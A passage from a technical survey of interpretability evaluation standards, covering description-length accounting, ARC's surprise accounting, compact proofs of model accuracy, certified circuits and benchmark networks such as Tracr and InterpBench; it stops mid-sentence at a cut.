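Lookup tables have passed several of the tests described so far, including causal scrubbing and the reconstruction scores of replacement models. They make no errors, but they are about as long as the behavior they explain. A description-length standard penalizes that length by adding the bits needed to state an explanation to the bits needed to correct its mistakes. The best explanation is the one with the lowest total.

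### The two-part code

The idea comes from statistics, where the *minimum description length* (MDL) principle helps people choose between models of a dataset. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives the usual formula. For data $x$ and candidate models $H$,

$$L(x) = \min_{H} \; \big[\, L(H) - \log_2 P(x \mid H) \,\big]$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the model. The second is the number needed to write down the data for someone who already has the model. An outcome that the model gave probability 1/2 takes one bit, an outcome with probability 1/8 takes three, and an outcome with probability 1 takes none.

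Suppose a network takes ten bits as input and outputs 1 if at least two of the first three are 1. Its behavior on all possible inputs can be written as a list of 1,024 ones and zeros. Suppose also that the correct rule takes 20 bits to state, while the simpler rule "the output equals the first bit" takes 10. The simpler rule is right on three quarters of the inputs.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits left over | Total |
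|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Lookup table | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 |
| "The output equals the first bit" | 10 | 831 | 841 |
| "At least two of the first three bits are 1" | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The lookup table doesn't reduce the total, since it only moves bits from one column to the other. The simpler rule is the shortest of the three explanations but leaves a lot to correct. If it predicts each output with 75% confidence, an output takes 0.415 bits when the rule is right and 2 bits when it is wrong, for an average of 0.811. The ranking also depends on how much behavior there is to explain. For only 15 inputs, a plain list of outputs would take 15 bits, which is less than the correct rule takes.

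Short explanations rarely fit by luck, because there are few of them. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that at most $2^k$ predictors can have a description of $k$ bits or fewer. So there are at most about a million rules of up to 20 bits, compared with $2^{1024}$ possible lists of outputs. Counting description length would help with the nonlinear alignment maps that let Sutter and colleagues match algorithms to untrained networks. The map would be part of the explanation, and a map that is a large neural network takes many bits to write down.

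In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) apply the two-part code to explanations of networks, calling the first part complexity and the second faithfulness. They recommend setting a minimum level of faithfulness and then looking for the least complex explanation that reaches it, because researchers have the network itself and not just noisy observations of it.

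For a mechanistic explanation, the data has to include something about the network's internals, such as its activations or parameters. Otherwise, the 20-bit rule above would be an equally good description of any network that computes the same function.

### Counting the bits in a sparse autoencoder

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a way of sending a network's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the dictionary of features once. For each token, the sender then lists which features are active and how strongly. If $L_0$ of the $D$ features are active and each strength takes $B$ bits, a token takes at most about

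$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D) \text{ bits}$$

They compare a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small with two extremes, using 7 bits for each number.

| What the sender transmits | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 65 active features out of 25,000 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| All 768 raw activations | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One feature out of a dictionary with an entry for every 128-token text | 7 + 1,999 | 2,006 |

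The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because it multiplies 7 by 1,999 instead of adding them, as the formula does. The autoencoder still has the shortest description, but the comparison somewhat favors it because its reconstruction loses 7% of the variance in the activations, while the two extremes lose none.

These figures leave out the dictionary because the sender transmits it only once. At 8 bits per number, a dictionary of 25,000 features takes about 154 million bits. Compared with sending raw activations, using the dictionary would save that many bits after roughly 39,000 tokens, which is a small amount of text. A dictionary with an entry for every possible text would never save as many bits as it takes to send.

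Sparsity alone favors ever larger dictionaries, because a larger one usually needs fewer active features for the same accuracy. Under description length, growth eventually stops being worthwhile. Doubling the GPT-2 dictionary would add one bit for every active feature, so the number of active features would have to fall from 65 to 62 to offset this.

To choose an autoencoder's size, Ayonrinde and colleagues set a limit on the reconstruction error and train autoencoders of different sizes that stay within it. They round the feature strengths as coarsely as the limit allows, then calculate the entropy of the rounded values, which is the average number of bits an efficient code would need. They choose the autoencoder with the lowest total number of bits.

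They tried this on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The widest autoencoders had features that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and the narrowest had features for tiny fragments. The shortest description came from an autoencoder in between, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is appealing, but the evidence that strokes are the better explanation is how they look in a sample of features, and the experiment didn't involve a language model.

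Description length can also help decide when a combination of two concepts should have its own feature. Suppose each concept occurs in 10% of inputs, independently of the other. An autoencoder could have two features, one for each concept, or three features, for "only the first", "only the second" and "both".

| | Average active features | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| Independent concepts, two features | 0.20 | 0.938 |
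| Independent concepts, three features | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| Concepts that occur together in 9% of inputs, two features | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| Concepts that occur together in 9% of inputs, three features | 0.11 | 0.598 |

Sparsity favors three features in both cases. Description length favors them only when the concepts usually occur together.

### Short descriptions of parameters

Activations are the results of a computation, and the parameters are what carry it out. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore look for a short description of the parameters. They point out that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but needlessly long. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), splits the network's full list of parameters $\theta^*$ into components $P_1, \dots, P_C$, each a list of the same length. Training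 pushes the components towards three properties:

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the network's parameters, $\sum_c P_c \approx \theta^*$.
- **Minimality:** for any one input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- **Simplicity:** each component involves as little computation as possible.

Faithfulness and minimality mean something different here than they do for circuits. Faithfulness requires matching the network's parameters, which is stricter than matching its outputs because networks with different parameters can behave identically. Minimality limits the number of components active on each input, not the total number.

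For simplicity, Braun and colleagues use the rank of the matrices in the active components, which is the number of independent directions a matrix acts on. If $s_c(x)$ is 1 when component $c$ is active on input $x$ and 0 otherwise, the quantity to minimize is

$$\sum_c s_c(x) \sum_\ell \mathrm{rank}(P_{c,\ell})$$

where $\ell$ runs over the network's weight matrices. (In practice, the method uses a smooth approximation.) Rank is a reasonable stand-in for length. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but if its rank is 1, two lists of 768 numbers are enough to specify it.

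*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows that these three conditions still allow a lookup table. The table has a simple component for each training input, which gives the right output on that input and counts as active only there. One more component, which is never active, makes the components add up as required. Each input then needs only one simple component, but none of the components is related to how the network works. A full two-part code would expose this trick by counting the whole table once, but the objective counts only the components active on each input.

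Bushnaq and colleagues exclude such tables by requiring that inactive components can be removed in any combination without changing the output. A component invented for one input would usually interfere with other inputs if left in. They train against an adversary that looks for the most damaging combination. On a language model with 67 million parameters, the result was only partly robust. After about 20 steps of search, the adversary could push the outputs to a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model's, and after 320 steps to 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues don't aim for complete robustness, because an adversary can also exploit random noise in circuitry that is barely in use. They admit they don't know how much robustness is enough.

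They also acknowledge that a short description of the parameters in use may not provide a short description of the computation. Simple matrices can interact in complicated ways with nonlinear functions between them, and there is no general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, takes the network as given and asks why it has some striking property, such as high accuracy. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from 2024, Jacob Hilton proposes to judge an explanation by how surprising the property remains:

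$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation has to include, and the second measures how unlikely the property still is given those coincidences. Both are in bits.

An explanation of this kind can assume that there is no structure beyond what it mentions, so it doesn't have to be a proof. For example, people estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros by treating the digits as random. Anyone can overturn such an estimate by pointing out further structure.

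Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The top and bottom halves each combine the same eight inputs through seven gates, and a final gate combines the two results. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

1. With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits.
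2. The final gate is an OR, which costs 1 bit to note because it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.
3. The NOT gates follow a pattern. At the first layer of gates, wherever one half of the circuit has a NOT, the other half doesn't. At later layers, the halves match. Noting this for 15 pairs of connections costs 15 bits. It implies that the two inputs to the final gate tend to disagree, with a correlation of −0.125, which raises the chance of TRUE to 78.125%. That leaves 91.17 bits.
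4. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This costs 7 more bits, one for each pair of gates. The bottom half is now exactly the negation of the top half, and "something or its opposite" is always true, so no surprise is left.

| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
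| The final OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Plus the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Plus the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The third row barely improves on the second because describing the pattern of NOT gates adds almost as much to the total description length as the pattern removes. The pattern becomes useful only in combination with the last step. Someone who stopped looking whenever a new observation failed to reduce the total on its own could have missed the explanation.

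According to Hilton, there is no reason to expect a better explanation once the total surprise matches the amount of optimization used to produce the property. He built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying it in negated form and joining the halves with an OR. This involved 23 binary choices, and the explanation lists the same 23, so it is complete by this standard.

Lookup tables fare better under this standard than earlier tests would suggest. If a network has memorized unrelated facts and no explanation has a lower total than a lookup table, the table is a good enough explanation. It is a poor explanation only if the network does something more regular than memorizing.

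### Trained networks with a few hundred parameters

A trained network is harder to explain than a hand-built circuit. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks. To explain one, a researcher must estimate its accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without extrapolating from sample runs. ARC considers a network fully understood if the estimate's total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network.

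ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks are recurrent, meaning they read one number at a time and update a few hidden neurons after each.

| Hidden neurons | Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | About 99.99% | Full |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | "More-or-less" full |
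| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Incomplete |

The smallest network has to pick the smaller of two numbers. It computes a score whose sign gives the answer. The score is a different weighted difference of the two numbers in each of six regions. In four regions, knowing which weight is larger is enough. In the other two, the weights have to be almost equal, and they match to within about one part in 2,048. From this, ARC calculates an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

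The surprise of this explanation is about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of various parameters, 4 for the comparisons in the first four regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC judges that this "plausibly matches" the amount of optimization that went into the network, but nobody has measured that amount. The number of bits in the weights is an upper limit on it, but with ten parameters stored at 32 bits each, that limit would be 320 bits, which is too loose to show that 40 is right.

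Checking every region takes too many bits in deeper networks, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries between the regions to shorten the work. For the 432-parameter network, it looked for features. One neuron roughly tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one, and four others compute related quantities. ARC used the same idea to build by hand a 22-neuron network that is 99% accurate.

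But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons are densely connected, and ARC couldn't match them to neurons in the handmade version and didn't work out how the approximations combine. ARC therefore considers the explanation incomplete, even though a finding like "this neuron tracks the running maximum" would count as a success in many circuit studies.

One reader took up the challenge in a comment that begins *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*. The reader fitted a simple formula to the activity of four neurons, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit), but had not examined ten others. Another reader found that the network's steps become linear once it is clear which neurons are active. This account needs a separate matrix for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy, so stating it in full could take many bits. A third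 reader asked for an estimate of the network's accuracy, with correlations deduced from the weights and not just observed. No one appears to have published a full explanation since.

ARC now focuses on the easier goal of estimating a network's average output more efficiently than by running it on samples. An ARC researcher reports an algorithm that does this for multilayer perceptrons, on average over random weights. Training adds structure that such an algorithm would miss unless someone specifies it. ARC's best guess is that this structure is best expressed as some form of compression, but the researcher says they don't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example.

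### The choice of language

All these totals depend on the language used to write the explanation. In Hilton's circuit, specifying that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit because the only alternative is an AND. If each gate could be any of the 16 possible functions of two bits, it would take 4 bits. A trained network has no obvious list of alternatives to count.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the size of a program that translates between the two languages. The choice of language therefore matters little when explanations differ by millions of bits. But a translator can easily take more than 40 bits, so for a network as small as ARC's, the choice could determine which explanation is shorter.

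Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a language that gives short descriptions to the structures people find easy to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. They prove that rewriting a network more briefly in such a language also shortens the whole explanation. The proof assumes that the language already ranks networks by how easy they are for people to interpret, but finding a language that does this is the difficult part, and the theorem doesn't show how.

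### Short descriptions that miss the mechanism

The shortest description of Hilton's circuit is "always TRUE", which reproduces every output but doesn't mention any gates. Surprise accounting avoids this problem because the explanation must account for why this particular circuit always outputs TRUE.

Describing the internals exactly isn't sufficient either. ARC's researcher gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. Because it had no training set, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine every weight in the network. That description is very short, but it doesn't explain how the network chooses a move, and reconstructing the weights from it takes an enormous amount of computation. The researcher speculates that a useful description might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

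Efficient coding can also favor the wrong features. Concepts that often occur together take fewer bits to describe when the combination has its own feature, so a code for the activations may well repeat the error of the transcoder in Olah's toy model, which memorized a frequently repeated input. Such a feature captures a regularity in the data rather than in the network's computation. Gauderis and colleagues respond to this kind of problem by requiring an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct each component it covers, and they allow researchers to check the reconstruction under interventions as well as on ordinary data.

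### The cost of the labels

People understand a circuit through sentences such as "these heads copy the name", but the published bit counts leave these sentences out. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the features as the explanation and note that putting them into words would take a further step. Gauderis and colleagues include a term for the difficulty of relating components to human concepts, but say that researchers have explored it less than the structural part. No published study of a circuit in a large language model appears to have counted the bits in the circuit's labels together with the errors those labels leave.

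Even for GPT-2 small, a description-length count would differ greatly from a faithfulness score. Specifying which 26 of the model's 144 attention heads belong to the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit takes about 95 bits, and assigning them to seven groups takes at most another 73. But the faithfulness test runs those heads with their original weights, about five million numbers that aren't counted as part of the explanation. To score the group labels, someone would have to predict the model's outputs from the descriptions alone and count the bits needed to correct the predictions.

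Current methods for judging labels do part of this. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a language model reads a feature's label and predicts how active the feature will be on each token. The best label is the one whose predictions correlate most closely with the real activity, regardless of length. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) has a language model rate labels from 1 to 5 for specificity and tells it to be wary of vague ones like "things". A two-part code would penalize vague labels without special instructions, because those labels would leave more to correct.

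Natural language autoencoders come closest to a full count. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes how one language model puts an activation into words and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the text. The reconstruction error measures what the words leave out, and the method works on large models, including Claude Opus 4.6. But it describes single activations rather than circuits, and its basic training objective doesn't penalize length. The descriptions also make false claims about the text the model was reading, and further training doesn't make these less frequent.

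## Proofs of performance built from an explanation

Unlike tests that rely on a sample of inputs, a proof can cover every input at once. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use proofs to grade explanations. On their account, a good explanation lets a researcher prove, with little computation, that a network is nearly as accurate as it really is. The theorem always has the form

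$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[M(x) \text{ is correct}\big] \ge b$$

where $M$ is the network, $D$ is the distribution of inputs and $b$ is the proven accuracy.

Each proof combines a program that computes $b$ from the network's weights with a written argument that $b$ never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Since the argument is short, Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the program. They don't count the time people spend studying the network.

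Some proofs of a network's accuracy require no understanding of how it works. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy but saves no compute. If the network is perfectly accurate, running it on half the inputs and counting the rest as wrong proves an accuracy of at least 50% with half the compute. A proof built from an explanation has to offer a better trade-off between compute and the accuracy it proves.

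The explanation lets the researcher skip work on parts that supposedly don't matter. But the proof has to hold whatever those parts do, so the researcher must assume the most damaging values they could take. Gross and colleagues call this *pessimal ablation*. In the max(A, B) network, a researcher whose explanation covers only A could prove an accuracy of only 50%, because B might always be 1, which would make the output wrong whenever the bit is 0. The circuit {A} scored higher under both zero ablation and resampling.

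### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head and no MLP, and the models are right on 99.92% of sequences on average.

The head attends much more to larger numbers, and the order of the numbers barely matters. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. The head then copies whatever it attends to, so for 12, 50, 7, 31 it attends almost entirely to the 50 and the network outputs 50. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of sequences.

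There are about 16.8 million possible sequences, and the proofs use three shortcuts to avoid running them all.

1. **Fewer distinct numbers.** The head's output is a weighted average of contributions from the four numbers. Suppose that in 12, 50, 7, 31 the 12 and the 7 together tipped the network towards a wrong answer. Whichever of them did more to cause the error would do at least as much harm if it filled both places. So if the network is right on 12, 50, 12, 31 and on 7, 50, 7, 31, it is also right on the original. (The proof assumes the worst about the small effects of position.) It is therefore enough to check sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and one other.
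2. **Grouping small numbers.** Since the head nearly ignores numbers well below the largest, the researchers choose a gap, usually between 1 and 5. They treat all numbers at least that far below the largest as one group and assume the worst about what the group contributes. If another number falls inside the gap, they count the sequence as wrong. In the network they studied most closely, this gives up about 6.9% of sequences.
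3. **Simplifying the attention scores.** The scores form a 64 × 64 table that is close to rank 1, with a main component about 620 times as large as the next. The proof uses the main components and a limit on the remaining error.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Fewer distinct numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Plus grouping | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
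| Plus simplified attention scores | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cheaper limit on the error | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |

The 95.3% proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every sequence. With the same amount of computation, a researcher without an explanation could check only a few sequences and prove an accuracy close to zero. The advantage grows with sequence length. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every sequence would take about $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3, but the same kind of proof proves an accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

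The later rows show weaker results. Simplifying the attention scores uses the most specific claim about the mechanism, yet it lowers the proven accuracy and saves no operations at this size. It reduces the work of checking the attention scores, but the researchers found no comparable shortcut for the copying step.

There is better evidence that more accurate explanations lead to stronger proofs. Proofs that treated the attention scores as rank 1 tended to establish higher accuracy for networks whose scores were closer to rank 1.

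### Small errors that add up

Suppose 100 unexplained parts each raise or lower a score by 0.1. If they are independent, they mostly cancel and the total is usually around 1. In the worst case it is 10. If the right answer normally leads by 5, the network will almost never make a mistake, but a worst-case proof will fail.

The same thing happened with the attention scores, which come from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main components of each matrix and tried to put an upper limit on the effect of the remainder. For one network, the table gives the largest difference that the remainder could make between two scores in the same row.

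| Method | Limit on the difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply the leftover matrices and look | 1.85 |
| Multiply them and use the product's largest singular value (the most it can stretch a vector) | 10.7 |
| Multiply the four matrices' separate largest singular values | 43 |
| Multiply their Frobenius norms (based on the sum of squared entries) | 2,732 |

On this scale, raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 7, so the true error hardly matters. But a limit of 2,732 is several times the difference in score between 0 and 63, so a proof that relied on it would be worthless. A better method lowered the limit to 5.7, but its version that avoids multiplying the matrices gives 97, so the last proof about the largest number reaches only 31.6%.

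Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. The errors may cancel only because they are effectively random. If so, a loose bound could mean either that the researcher has misunderstood the mechanism or that there is nothing more to understand. This problem should be worse in deeper networks, because each layer passes its errors on to the next.

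In AXRP's podcast interview *40* (2025), Gross describes attempts to fine-tune networks to reduce this noise. Interference from circuits that are useful on other inputs is harder to remove, because suppressing it would damage those circuits. Another option is to replace worst-case guarantees with the kind of estimate that ARC, which funded the study, uses in surprise accounting.

### An MLP that approximates an integral

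The networks that find the largest number have no MLP. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer that has one, with 512 neurons. The transformer adds two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 59, where counting starts again from 0 after 58. Earlier researchers had described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but they had confirmed the description only by running all 3,481 pairs of numbers, so their explanation of that layer was no shorter than a lookup table.

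The network represents each number as an angle on a circle, at several frequencies. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron responds mainly to one frequency $k$, with its own phase $\phi$, and writes its output with a phase of about $2\phi$. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

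The right-hand side is largest when the candidate answer $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 59, so the correct answer gets the highest score. Each neuron acts like one of the rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. The neuron's phase determines where the rectangle samples the curve, and its weights determine the rectangle's width.

This picture leads to a proof that takes little compute. The slope of the curve is never more than 2, which limits how far the curve can deviate from each rectangle. The limit doesn't depend on $a$, $b$ or $c$, so a single pass over the neurons covers every input. For the network's four main frequencies, the proof bounds the error at 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual error is 3% to 5%. Some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps, and these errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues had no computationally efficient way to prove it.

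Their result bounds the error of one step in the MLP, not the network's accuracy. The explanation behind it was also incomplete. When $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite on the circle, their average is close to zero, so under this explanation the right answer should barely stand out. The network's scores did not have this weakness. A formula that includes the weakness explained 86% of the variance in the scores, while a simpler formula without it explained 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a second, weaker frequency in most neurons, which helps most when the main signal is weak. They noticed the problem by comparing the formulas with the network's scores, and the error bound did not reveal it.

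### Circuits certified over a region

Hadad and colleagues prove something different: that a circuit stays faithful throughout a continuous region of inputs. They take an image and consider every other image whose pixels each differ from it by at most $\epsilon$. Throughout this region, the circuit $C$ and the full network $G$ must give nearly the same logit for the correct class:

$$|f_C(z) - f_G(z)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the region}$$

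To check this, they join the circuit and the network into one larger network that takes a single image as input and outputs both sets of logits. An existing program for verifying neural networks then computes guaranteed bounds on the difference between the two sets.

The experiment compared two versions of a search that removes one part of the network at a time by zero-ablating it. The ordinary version checks faithfulness on three images, and the certified version requires a guarantee of faithfulness for the regions around those images.

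| Network's task | Parts in network | Ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that hold over the region | Certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

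Most of the ordinary circuits therefore fail on images that people could hardly tell from the originals. On average, the certified circuits need only one to three more parts. (The percentages leave out the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.)

A further guarantee keeps the image fixed and covers every replacement value that the parts outside the circuit could take on nearby images. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation met this requirement only 33% to 63% of the time. But the guarantee is limited, because the replacement values come from almost identical images and so preserve most of the information that ablation is supposed to remove. If the region of nearby images is small enough, even an empty circuit passes. This happened once, in a run that required both guarantees, and Hadad and colleagues excluded it from their results.

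Hadad and colleagues also study how small a certified circuit can be. The strictest grade, above quasi-, local and subset-minimality, is *cardinal minimality*, which means that no working circuit has fewer parts. Adding a part can break a working circuit, as in the XOR network. They prove that if this never happens, the simple search always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. Requiring both guarantees together rules out such failures under two conditions. The region for replacement values must include the region for inputs, and any mixture of activations from different images in the replacement region must also be possible for a single image there. The second condition is demanding because neurons that read the same image don't vary independently.

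The same property makes it possible to prove that no smaller circuit exists. A *blocking set* is a group of parts whose removal breaks the network, so every working circuit must include at least one of its members. If removing P breaks the network, and removing Q and R together also breaks it, then every working circuit has at least two parts. On the digit network, Hadad and colleagues tested groups of up to three neurons, which took thousands of checks per image. Some of the circuits found by the simple search were as small as possible.

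The smallest circuit isn't always the best explanation. In the max(A, B) network under zero ablation, a proof that the circuit {A} is as small as possible also proves that it leaves out the backup, B.

### Valid proofs of incomplete explanations

If a proof is valid, its bound is true even if the explanation that inspired it is misleading. Gross and colleagues' proofs leave a small gap because they treat the weights as exact real numbers, while computers round them. But a true bound doesn't show that the explanation captures the whole mechanism.

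Suppose a researcher proves that, in the max(A, B) network, A copies the bit and B is never 1 when the bit is 0. These facts prove 100% accuracy. But they would also be true if B were always 0, so the proof leaves out the fact that B could do the task alone.

The proofs about the largest number have a similar weakness. Gross and colleagues concede that their proofs explain little about what the network is doing before the step that simplifies the attention scores. The 95.3% proof relies mainly on the general structure of an attention head, while the proof that uses the network's preference for larger numbers reaches only 67.5%. Even that proof can be written without noticing that attention rises steadily with a number's size.

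To measure how much understanding a proof contains, Gross and colleagues count its *unexplained dimensions*, roughly the number of values it still has to check one by one. Running the model on every sequence leaves about $2^{30}$, the 95.3% proof leaves $2^{14}$, and the 67.5% proof leaves $2^{12}$. This measure favors the 67.5% proof, which uses the more detailed explanation, but there is no rule for weighing that advantage against the lower accuracy it guarantees.

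The result also depends on the researcher's skill at writing proofs. When Gross and colleagues left out one algebraic trick, the accuracy proven by grouping fell from 70.2% to 34.9%, although their explanation of the network had not changed. A poor bound is therefore weak evidence against an explanation until someone has tried hard to improve the proof.

Gross thinks proofs could be used to grade explanations written by AI systems. A language model can label neurons plausibly without anyone knowing whether the labels are right, but it can't fake a short proof of a tight bound on the network's performance. Such a proof would be a useful check even if it left out some of the network's backup mechanisms.

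So far, researchers have applied these methods only to small networks, as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes. The digit network that Hadad and colleagues certified has 10,479 parameters. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that more detailed explanations gave better bounds for networks that do modular addition or multiply group elements, but that people had to write the proofs by hand. It suggests building proofs from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several layers at once. Gross explains that this would require limits on how far the features are from the real activations and on how strongly the features interact. If the features' effects simply added up, a researcher could study each feature once instead of following every input through the network.

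*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a proof for a three-edge circuit that closes quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2. An automated solver verified it on 1,280 prompts. To make this possible, the researchers removed the model's normalization steps and replaced some of its attention heads with programs, so the proof applies to the altered model, not the original trained one.

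## Testing the standards on networks whose mechanism is known

A good test accepts true explanations and rejects false ones. Researchers can check this only on a network whose mechanism they already know, and the surest way to get such a network is to build it.

### Programs compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. An instruction that handles each token separately becomes an MLP layer, and one that gathers information from other tokens becomes an attention head.

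One of their programs computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". An MLP layer marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, and an attention head averages the marks. For "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the output at the last letter is 2/4. Nothing else in the network contributes, so anyone can check a proposed circuit against the program.

In the earlier sections, two compiled circuits passed all of Shi and colleagues' strict tests, and three search methods recovered a compiled circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined it by resampling. But compiled networks are unusually easy to explain. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of their weights are zero and that each variable has its own directions in the residual stream. A method that works on such a network may fail on one that learned its weights from data.

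### Networks trained to match a program

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that each learned to implement a known circuit. Of these, 85 implement compiled programs, and one implements a simplified version of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit.

Gupta and colleagues built on an existing training method that uses interchange interventions. They assigned each part of the program to particular attention heads or MLP layers, made the same swap in the program and the network, and penalized the network whenever its output differed from the program's. They trained the network until its interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) reached 100%.

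This method never intervenes on the parts outside the circuit, so those parts can still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that should compute $3x + 2$ in one of its three nodes. The other two nodes might contribute $x$ and $-x$:

$$\text{output} = (3x + 2) + x - x$$

For $x = 1$, the output is 5. If a researcher replaces the first node's value with its value from a run on $x = 5$, the output is 17 + 1 − 1 = 17, as the program predicts. But replacing only the second node's value in the same way gives 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, although that node is supposed to do nothing.

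In practice, too, networks trained this way had perfect IIA, but nodes outside their circuits often affected the output. So even when the mechanism is known, an explanation can have perfect IIA and still leave out working parts of the network.

For InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the values of parts outside the circuit during training and penalized any resulting error. The finished networks passed both checks on all the validation data. Mean ablation confirmed that only the circuit's parts mattered, but zero ablation did not, because the training allows other parts to contribute a constant. They concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that zero ablation is reputed to be unreliable.

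They then ran five search methods on 16 of the networks. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge outside it.

- ACDC, which tests edges one at a time, and the gradient-based EAP-IG did best. The difference between them was not statistically clear.
- Subnetwork probing, which learns what to keep, came a close third when it selected edges. When it selected whole nodes, it did clearly worse than ACDC (p ≈ 0.0004).
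- Plain edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses a cruder gradient estimate than EAP-IG, did poorly.

Earlier comparisons relied largely on circuits found by hand and showed no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing on nodes. A benchmark with known answers can therefore settle questions that published circuits can't. But the ranking may not carry over to ordinary networks. Gupta and colleagues found that InterpBench networks, possibly because of their strict training, have very small gradients, which would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. ACDC, by contrast, uses the same kind of intervention that was used to train the networks. Each network also performs only one task, so its features are too few to overlap as they do in language models. A method that fails on InterpBench probably has a real problem, but success there is weaker evidence that a method works.

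### Group multiplication as matrix multiplication

Three teams have studied another kind of small network, which learned its own solution to a simple mathematical task. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call this set the group $S_5$, its members *permutations* and the combining of two members *multiplication*. The network receives two permutations, $x$ and $y$, and has to output their product. It has one hidden layer and gives each candidate answer $z$ the score

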